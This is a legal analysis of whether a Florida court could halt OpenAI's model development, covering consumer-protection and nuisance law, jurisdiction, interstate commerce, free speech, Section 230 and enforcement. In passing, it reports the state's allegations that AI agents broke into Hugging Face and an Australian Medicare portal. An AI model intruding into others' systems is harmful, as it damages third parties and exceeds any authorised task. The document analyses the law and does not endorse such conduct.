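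The state's best argument is that ChatGPT is one product whose underlying model changes. The Florida Attorney General's Office describes GPT-4, GPT-4o and the GPT-5 family as updates to ChatGPT. On that view, the next model is the next version of the product already in dispute, and Florida does not have to wait for someone to be hurt. FDUTPA covers people who are likely to violate it and lets courts reasonably restrict a defendant's future activities. If OpenAI rushed the testing of GPT-4o, the state can argue that the company is likely to rush testing again.

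The violation must take place in "trade or commerce", which Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing a good or service. Training a model inside a company does not easily fit that definition. OpenAI would meet it when it advertised the model or offered it to customers.

The unfairness claim has a similar limit. In the complaint, the state applies a three-part test from *Porsche Cars North America v. Diamond* (2014), under which a practice must:

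1. cause substantial injury to consumers;
2. produce no benefits to consumers or competition that outweigh the injury;
3. cause injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided.

Hugging Face and the Australian government were not injured as consumers of ChatGPT. FDUTPA also excludes claims for personal injury or death, and for damage to property that was not part of the consumer transaction. Florida can reply that it wants to stop a practice, not collect compensation for an injury. That may preserve its claims about harm to ChatGPT users, but a break-in at another company is still not a consumer transaction.

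Public nuisance is a better basis for the halt because it doesn't require a sale. The state defines a nuisance as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health, which is broad enough to include a sabotaged water supply. Courts can sometimes stop a nuisance before it causes harm, but they traditionally want strong proof that the harm is coming. Florida's nuisance statute allows a temporary injunction without a bond, but legislators wrote it mainly for buildings and other premises, and it protects lawful business that does not contribute to the nuisance.

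The nuisance finding that Florida requested in June is also about selling and distributing ChatGPT, not developing it. The state could amend its complaint to add claims about AI agents and model training, which would answer the objection that it wants an order unrelated to its lawsuit. Florida would still have to show that the new claims were likely to succeed.

An order requiring OpenAI to test a new model before releasing it in Florida would fit the existing claims much better than an order stopping development. It would cover models that haven't been built yet, but would restrict only their release, which is when consumer protection law normally starts to apply.

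### A refusal in the Snap case

Uthmeier has lost a similar request before. In August 2025 he asked a federal court to make Snap, the company behind Snapchat, obey a Florida law, HB 3. The law bars children under 14 from opening accounts on certain social media sites and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. Judge Mark Walker refused on 13 August because he found the law probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025).

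Walker had reached that conclusion two months earlier in a case brought by technology industry groups. He found that young people have free speech rights even without their parents' consent, and that Florida could address addictive platforms in less burdensome ways. "A prerequisite to temporary injunctive relief is a substantial likelihood of success," he wrote in the Snap order, as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Won't Order Snap To Comply With Florida Social Media Restrictions*. Florida had not shown that likelihood, so the harm to children was not enough to justify an injunction.

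The reason for the refusal has since weakened. In November 2025 a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, let the state enforce HB 3 while the appeal continued. The majority thought the law would probably survive. The decision was temporary and did not settle whether HB 3 is constitutional, but Florida can use it to argue that Walker was wrong about the state's chances.

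The Snap case still shows that the attorney general, like anyone else, has to prove he is likely to succeed. His position there was stronger in one respect, because HB 3 set out exactly what a platform had to do. Florida's motion against OpenAI relies on no comparable state law on developing AI models, so the judge would have to derive OpenAI's duty from general words such as "unfair" and "nuisance". But OpenAI can't defeat the whole motion by attacking one new statute.

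### A narrow order that a court granted

A California court has already issued an emergency order against OpenAI, much smaller than the one Florida wants. An anonymous woman, Jane Doe, alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions about her. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), filed by her lawyers at Edelson PC, asked for a temporary restraining order, faster access to evidence and a hearing on a longer injunction. The defendants included Altman and four of the five OpenAI entities that Florida is suing.

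On 13 April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May, when the court was to consider a longer order, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). He also ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April. OpenAI had already suspended the account on 8 April, the day before Doe sued.

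Doe alleged an immediate danger to one identifiable person. She said OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025, but that an employee had restored it the next day. The man had since been charged with four felonies, found incompetent to stand trial and released from a mental health facility. OpenAI could comply by keeping one account disabled, and anyone could check whether it had.

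California law also made her task somewhat easier. Judges there weigh likely success against the harm each side would suffer, so a strong showing on harm can partly offset doubts about the claim. Florida's test is less flexible. Even so, Uthmeier might have more success with an order of this kind, which would be more specific than any of his six requests. It could, for example, require OpenAI to keep accounts locked when its own systems have flagged a credible threat of violence.

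### What happens after a ruling?

Whichever side lost could appeal to the Sixth District Court of Appeal in Lakeland within 30 days, without waiting for a trial. The appeal judges would decide questions of law for themselves, such as whether "trade or commerce" includes training a model. They would defer more to the trial judge on the facts, provided the order contained clear findings on all four parts of the test. Florida's appeal courts regularly reverse injunctions that lack such findings.

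An appeal by OpenAI would not automatically suspend the order, so a halt could take effect before any higher court had reviewed it. The company would have to ask the trial judge for a stay and, if that failed, ask the appeal court. It could also ask the trial judge at any time to dissolve or change the injunction, and Rule 1.610 requires a hearing within five days of OpenAI requesting one.

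## Could a Florida court lawfully stop AI development elsewhere?

A Florida court probably could not lawfully stop AI development elsewhere in the form that Florida wants. The Highlands County court very likely has power over OpenAI and could restrict what the company offers to Floridians. But no state court is known to have stopped an AI developer's research in another state, and the constitutional limits on one state controlling business in another are the largest obstacle. Free speech is a bigger problem for the requests about how ChatGPT writes and who may use it.

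The nearest attempt was a very different case from March 2026, in which a man asked a Vermont court for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its AI model. He said he had identified four "entities" in the model. The judge refused the request the next day, according to the Vermont Superior Court's *Entry Regarding Motion* (2026).

### Power over OpenAI and Altman

A Florida court can hear claims against an out-of-state company only if Florida's long-arm statute covers the company's conduct, such as doing business in the state. The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process also requires that the claims arise from or relate to the company's dealings with Florida.

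The consumer claims should pass both tests. In *Ford Motor v. Montana* (2021), the US Supreme Court let people sue Ford in the states where they were injured because Ford marketed the same car models there, even though it had first sold the cars involved elsewhere. OpenAI's position in Florida is similar, as the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company earns millions of dollars a year from users in the state.

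The AI agent incidents are harder to connect to Florida. *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017) requires a sufficient link between the state and each claim, and the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal have no obvious one. If Florida added claims about them, OpenAI could object to those claims alone. Florida could answer that OpenAI develops models to put them into ChatGPT, so development is part of how it serves the Florida market.

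Altman has a better chance than OpenAI of being dismissed from the case. Florida's Supreme Court held in *Doe v. Thompson* (1993) that Florida courts do not have jurisdiction over an executive solely because of work the executive did for a company while outside the state. The rule has an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct, so the state will probably rely on its claims that Altman knowingly misled the public and overruled safety staff.

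Megan Garcia took a different approach to suing the founders of Character Technologies, whose chatbot she blames for her son's suicide. She conceded that neither the long-arm statute nor due process gave the court power over them directly, but argued that the company was their "alter ego", meaning they controlled it so completely, and misused it so badly, that the court could disregard the separation between them and the company. Judge Anne Conway's *Order* (2025) in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida gave her 90 days to gather evidence on this. The founders renewed their objection in August 2025, according to Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025). No ruling on the renewed objection is publicly known, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

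Dropping Altman from the case would barely weaken an order to stop development. A Florida injunction against a company also binds its officers once they have notice of it, so he would still have to obey it when running OpenAI.

A court with power over a defendant can sometimes control what the defendant does elsewhere. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch* (1952), the US Supreme Court let a federal court in Texas stop a Texas resident from infringing a trademark in Mexico. But Congress had written the trademark law with a wide reach. The Highlands County judge would be applying Florida law, and *Steele* did not decide whether that law can govern work in California.

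### One state controlling work in another

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade among the states. Courts have inferred from it that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

The Supreme Court narrowed the limit in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. The law mainly affected farmers in other states, who raised nearly all the pork Californians ate. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. The justices rejected that rule and upheld the law.

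The decision would help Florida defend an order barring OpenAI from offering Floridians any new model that lacked independent guardrails. OpenAI might change its training everywhere to keep its Florida customers, but this would be a side effect of a local sales rule, as it was for the pork farmers.

Under the halt Florida has requested, OpenAI would apparently have to stop developing models even if it withdrew ChatGPT from Florida, whereas a farmer could escape California's rule by selling pork in other states. In *Ross*, the justices distinguished California's law from one that directly regulated transactions wholly outside a state by people with no necessary connection to that state. OpenAI does have a connection to Florida, so the comparison is imperfect, but an order about training in California for customers in Ohio comes uncomfortably close to that kind of law.

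OpenAI could also cite *BMW v. Gore* (1996), in which the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish a company in order to change its lawful conduct in other states. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require outside approval before they train a model. The order Florida wants would forbid something that California, OpenAI's home state, has chosen to allow.

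States could also make conflicting demands. The attorneys general of eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that nine state courts are now set to consider many of the same claims in parallel. Iowa's lawsuit has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If Iowa's judge required one kind of test before training and Florida's required another, OpenAI might have to satisfy both or stop training.

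Florida's best precedent is *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), in which the US Supreme Court sided with Georgia against smelters in Tennessee whose fumes were killing Georgia's forests. Florida can argue that a dangerous AI model is similar, because the source is in one state and the harm can reach another. But Georgia proved that the fumes were crossing the border, and it sued in a federal court that did not have to impose Georgia's law on Tennessee. Florida is asking a Florida court to apply Florida law, mostly to prevent harm that has not reached the state.

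When a Hawaii resident sued to keep OpenAI out of his state, the company told the federal judge that barring it from Hawaii would not remedy the future harms he feared, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). Florida could use the same argument to claim that only a wider order would work against a global danger. That may be true, but it does not give a single state more power.

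No court is known to have decided how these limits apply to AI development. The Highlands County judge might not have to decide that question, because the judge could read Florida's consumer protection law, FDUTPA, as not covering research in California. Courts generally presume that a state's statutes apply only within its borders unless legislators indicate otherwise.

### Free speech

The First Amendment restricts court orders as well as statutes. Its effect on Florida's motion varies a great deal from one request to another.

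#### Training a model

OpenAI could argue that a model is a means of producing speech, and that stopping its training is like stopping a newspaper from building a printing press. Federal appeals courts have treated computer code as partly expressive, including in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), but they have let the government regulate what code does more freely than what it expresses.

Florida should have a fairly strong reply to a First Amendment objection. Training a model means running calculations on a large number of chips, and the state's concern about agents that break into servers is unrelated to anyone's opinions. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookstore as a public nuisance because of prostitution on the premises. The closure stopped book sales, but the state was not targeting the books. However, if Florida used ChatGPT's answers to justify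 the halt, the order would look more like an attempt to control speech. No court is known to have decided whether the First Amendment protects training a model.

#### What ChatGPT writes

The ruling in Garcia's case is still the main one in Florida on chatbot output. Judge Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, comparing the company to a beer seller that could defend its customers' rights. She then declined to hold, "at this stage", that the output was speech.

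Conway objected that the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining what made them alike. They "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", she wrote. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind a chatbot.) She also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who in a 2024 case about social media doubted that a person has made an expressive choice when an AI system makes the decision.

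Goldman, a law professor, argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) that strings of words are speech by definition and that the only real question is who is speaking. He calls the contrary view plainly wrong. FIRE, a free speech group, similarly argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that assembling words into intelligible messages "is the essence of speech." A free speech specialist in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warns that a government could make chatbots recognize only two genders if their output had no protection.

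The critics have the better argument about output in general, since people use chatbots to get information and ideas. But no appeals court has reviewed Conway's ruling, and the Highlands County judge can follow her reasoning or ignore it. The trial court dismissed the case after the settlement and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

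OpenAI may be able to supply what Conway found missing. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the OpenAI Foundation publishes "Model Specifications" that set policies for ChatGPT, and that Altman personally chose which features to release. These allegations suggest that people at OpenAI decided how ChatGPT should respond, which is the kind of human choice Barrett was looking for.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a case about ChatGPT falsely telling a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had embezzled money. The journalist had seen warnings that the chatbot could be wrong and never published the claim, the ABA Journal reported. The ruling did not settle the constitutional status of ChatGPT's output, and it helps OpenAI more on accuracy and disclaimers than on whether a state can control what ChatGPT writes.

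#### First-person language

A ban on "I" would control the wording of true and harmless answers, and the judge would impose it before any trial. The Supreme Court has been hostile to such orders since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), when it overturned an injunction that had shut down a newspaper as a public nuisance. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes Character Technologies' related argument that an order fundamentally changing its chatbots would violate users' right to receive speech.

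Florida can argue that human-like language is a design feature that deceives people. Conway accepted part of this theory when she let Garcia's FDUTPA claim proceed. Garcia alleged that the company's chatbots insisted they were real people and that her son believed it. Goldman rejects Conway's distinction between an app's design and its ideas because, he argues, a court can't discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. First-person language is a good example.

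The judge could solve most of this problem by forbidding ChatGPT to claim to be human. That claim is false, so a free speech defense would be weak. ChatGPT's use of "I" is not false in the same way, particularly if the screen identifies ChatGPT as an AI system. No court is known to have ruled on a ban on first-person language.

The request to stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations faces a similar objection. Goldman cites an Illinois ruling that rejected claims over addiction to the game platform Roblox, partly because speech does not lose protection by being engaging.

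#### A ban on use by minors

Minors have First Amendment rights too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. A general chatbot is legally harder to restrict than a violent game, because a ban would also keep teenagers from using it for schoolwork such as algebra.

The law on age checks has moved in Florida's favor. Florida's HB 3 includes age-verification rules and restricts children's social media accounts. In January 2025, an adult-industry trade group argued that the age-verification rules substantially burdened websites and their users (Free Speech Coalition's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025)). That May, Goldman wrote that the First Amendment categorically prohibited mandatory online age checks. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme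 Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic sites to verify age. The later appeals ruling on HB 3's social media rules also favored the state.

These rulings support an age check more than a total ban. The Texas law covered sexual material that minors had no right to see, while teenagers can lawfully read most of what ChatGPT writes. Even HB 3 does not restrict 16- and 17-year-olds, so Florida is asking the judge to be stricter about ChatGPT than its legislators were about social media. A rule requiring parental consent would be much easier to defend. No court is known to have decided whether a state can keep all minors off a general-purpose chatbot.

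### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people usually can't sue a social network over another user's post.

Section 230 is a poor fit for ChatGPT because a company loses the law's protection for content it helped create, even in part, and ChatGPT composes its own answers. OpenAI could argue that the user's question and the websites in its training data are the real sources of those answers, or rely on the law when ChatGPT simply reproduces a web page. No federal appeals court is known to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's original answers.

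OpenAI would also have trouble combining a Section 230 defense with its free speech argument. The more it describes ChatGPT's answers as its own expression, the less they look like someone else's information. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used similar reasoning to hold that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations. Goldman suggests that Character Technologies may have emphasized its users' right to receive speech partly to avoid saying whether it was a publisher.

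Much of Florida's motion would fall outside Section 230, even if a court read the statute broadly. OpenAI writes its own advertisements and trains its own models, so restricting those activities does not require treating it as the publisher of someone else's words.

### Federal law and federal policy

The remand left OpenAI free to argue ordinary preemption, which rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, but the company would have difficulty finding a federal law that conflicts with Florida's claims. COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, blocks inconsistent state rules, but a federal appeals court in California held in *Jones v. Google* (2023) that states can offer remedies for the same violations. Congress has passed no general law on developing frontier AI. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, gives the state's best reply: "No law has an AI exemption."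 EPIC means that ordinary consumer protection law applies to new technology unless legislators provide otherwise.

The White House has opposed many state AI rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same executive order, he called for a federal law overriding many of them, though not those protecting children. He has since sounded less consistent about regulation in general. In November 2026 he accepted some "guardrails", according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, but later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...*.

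An executive order can't override state law by itself. The Justice Department could support OpenAI in court, but it would still need a constitutional or statutory argument, most likely one based on the Commerce Clause. There is no public sign that it has intervened in Florida's case.

Congress could change the law on this question, but had not done so by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. OpenAI can fairly argue that Congress is considering giving a national body the job Florida wants to give a county judge. That is a good reason for the judge to be cautious, but proposals that have not been enacted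 do not preempt state law.

### How would a judge enforce a halt?

Florida would have to show that OpenAI had broken the order, and the judge could then hold the company in contempt of court. Civil contempt is meant to force compliance, for example through a fine for each day a banned training run continues. Criminal contempt punishes a past violation and requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

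Very large fines might require a jury trial. A Virginia judge fined a union $52 million for repeatedly violating a detailed injunction during a strike. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that these fines were criminal punishment, even though the judge had announced the amounts in advance, so the union was entitled to a jury trial. A detailed order about model development could lead to the same dispute. Small fines would avoid it, but they would do little to deter a company of OpenAI's size.

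Florida would also have trouble enforcing an order outside the state, because its officers can't shut down a data center in California. States must generally honor each other's final judgments, but a temporary injunction is not final, so California's courts would probably not have to enforce it. Florida would still have leverage, because OpenAI has paying customers there and would not want a reputation for defying courts.

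The judge would also need a way to recognize a new model. A large training run is hard to hide from someone with access to a company's records, because it uses thousands of chips for weeks and leaves logs and saved copies of the model. Smaller changes are harder to classify. OpenAI could make a product more capable by giving an existing model more reinforcement learning, training a small model to imitate a large one, or changing the instructions and tools around a model without retraining it.

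The order could use one of several tests:

- **Computing power.** California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later modifications. This is fairly easy to measure, but it would miss a smaller model with dangerous skills.
- **Capability.** The order could cover any model that exceeded current ones on specified tests, such as hacking tests. This is closer to the danger, but OpenAI would often learn the result only after training the model.
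- **Any further training.** This would be the hardest test to evade, but it would also stop OpenAI from fixing safety problems in its existing models.

The best test would probably combine computing power with a short list of dangerous capabilities. Any test would be hard to enforce if it were vague, because courts don't usually hold a party in contempt for misreading an unclear order.

To check whether OpenAI was obeying the order, the judge could require sworn monthly reports from its executives and appoint an expert to inspect its computing records, keeping trade secrets under seal. The outside assessors who already work inside OpenAI might notice a violation if it fell within the agreed scope of their work, and employees could report one.

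Even a much narrower order, like the California one against OpenAI, can be complicated to enforce. Jane Doe asked the court to make OpenAI cut off her alleged stalker's access to ChatGPT, stop him from opening new accounts, and tell her if he tried, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026). OpenAI may not recognize him if he uses another name.

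An order restricting the release of new models in Florida would be far easier to enforce than one halting their development. The attorney general's staff could open ChatGPT in Tallahassee, see which models it offered, and ask OpenAI for proof that each new one had passed the required tests.
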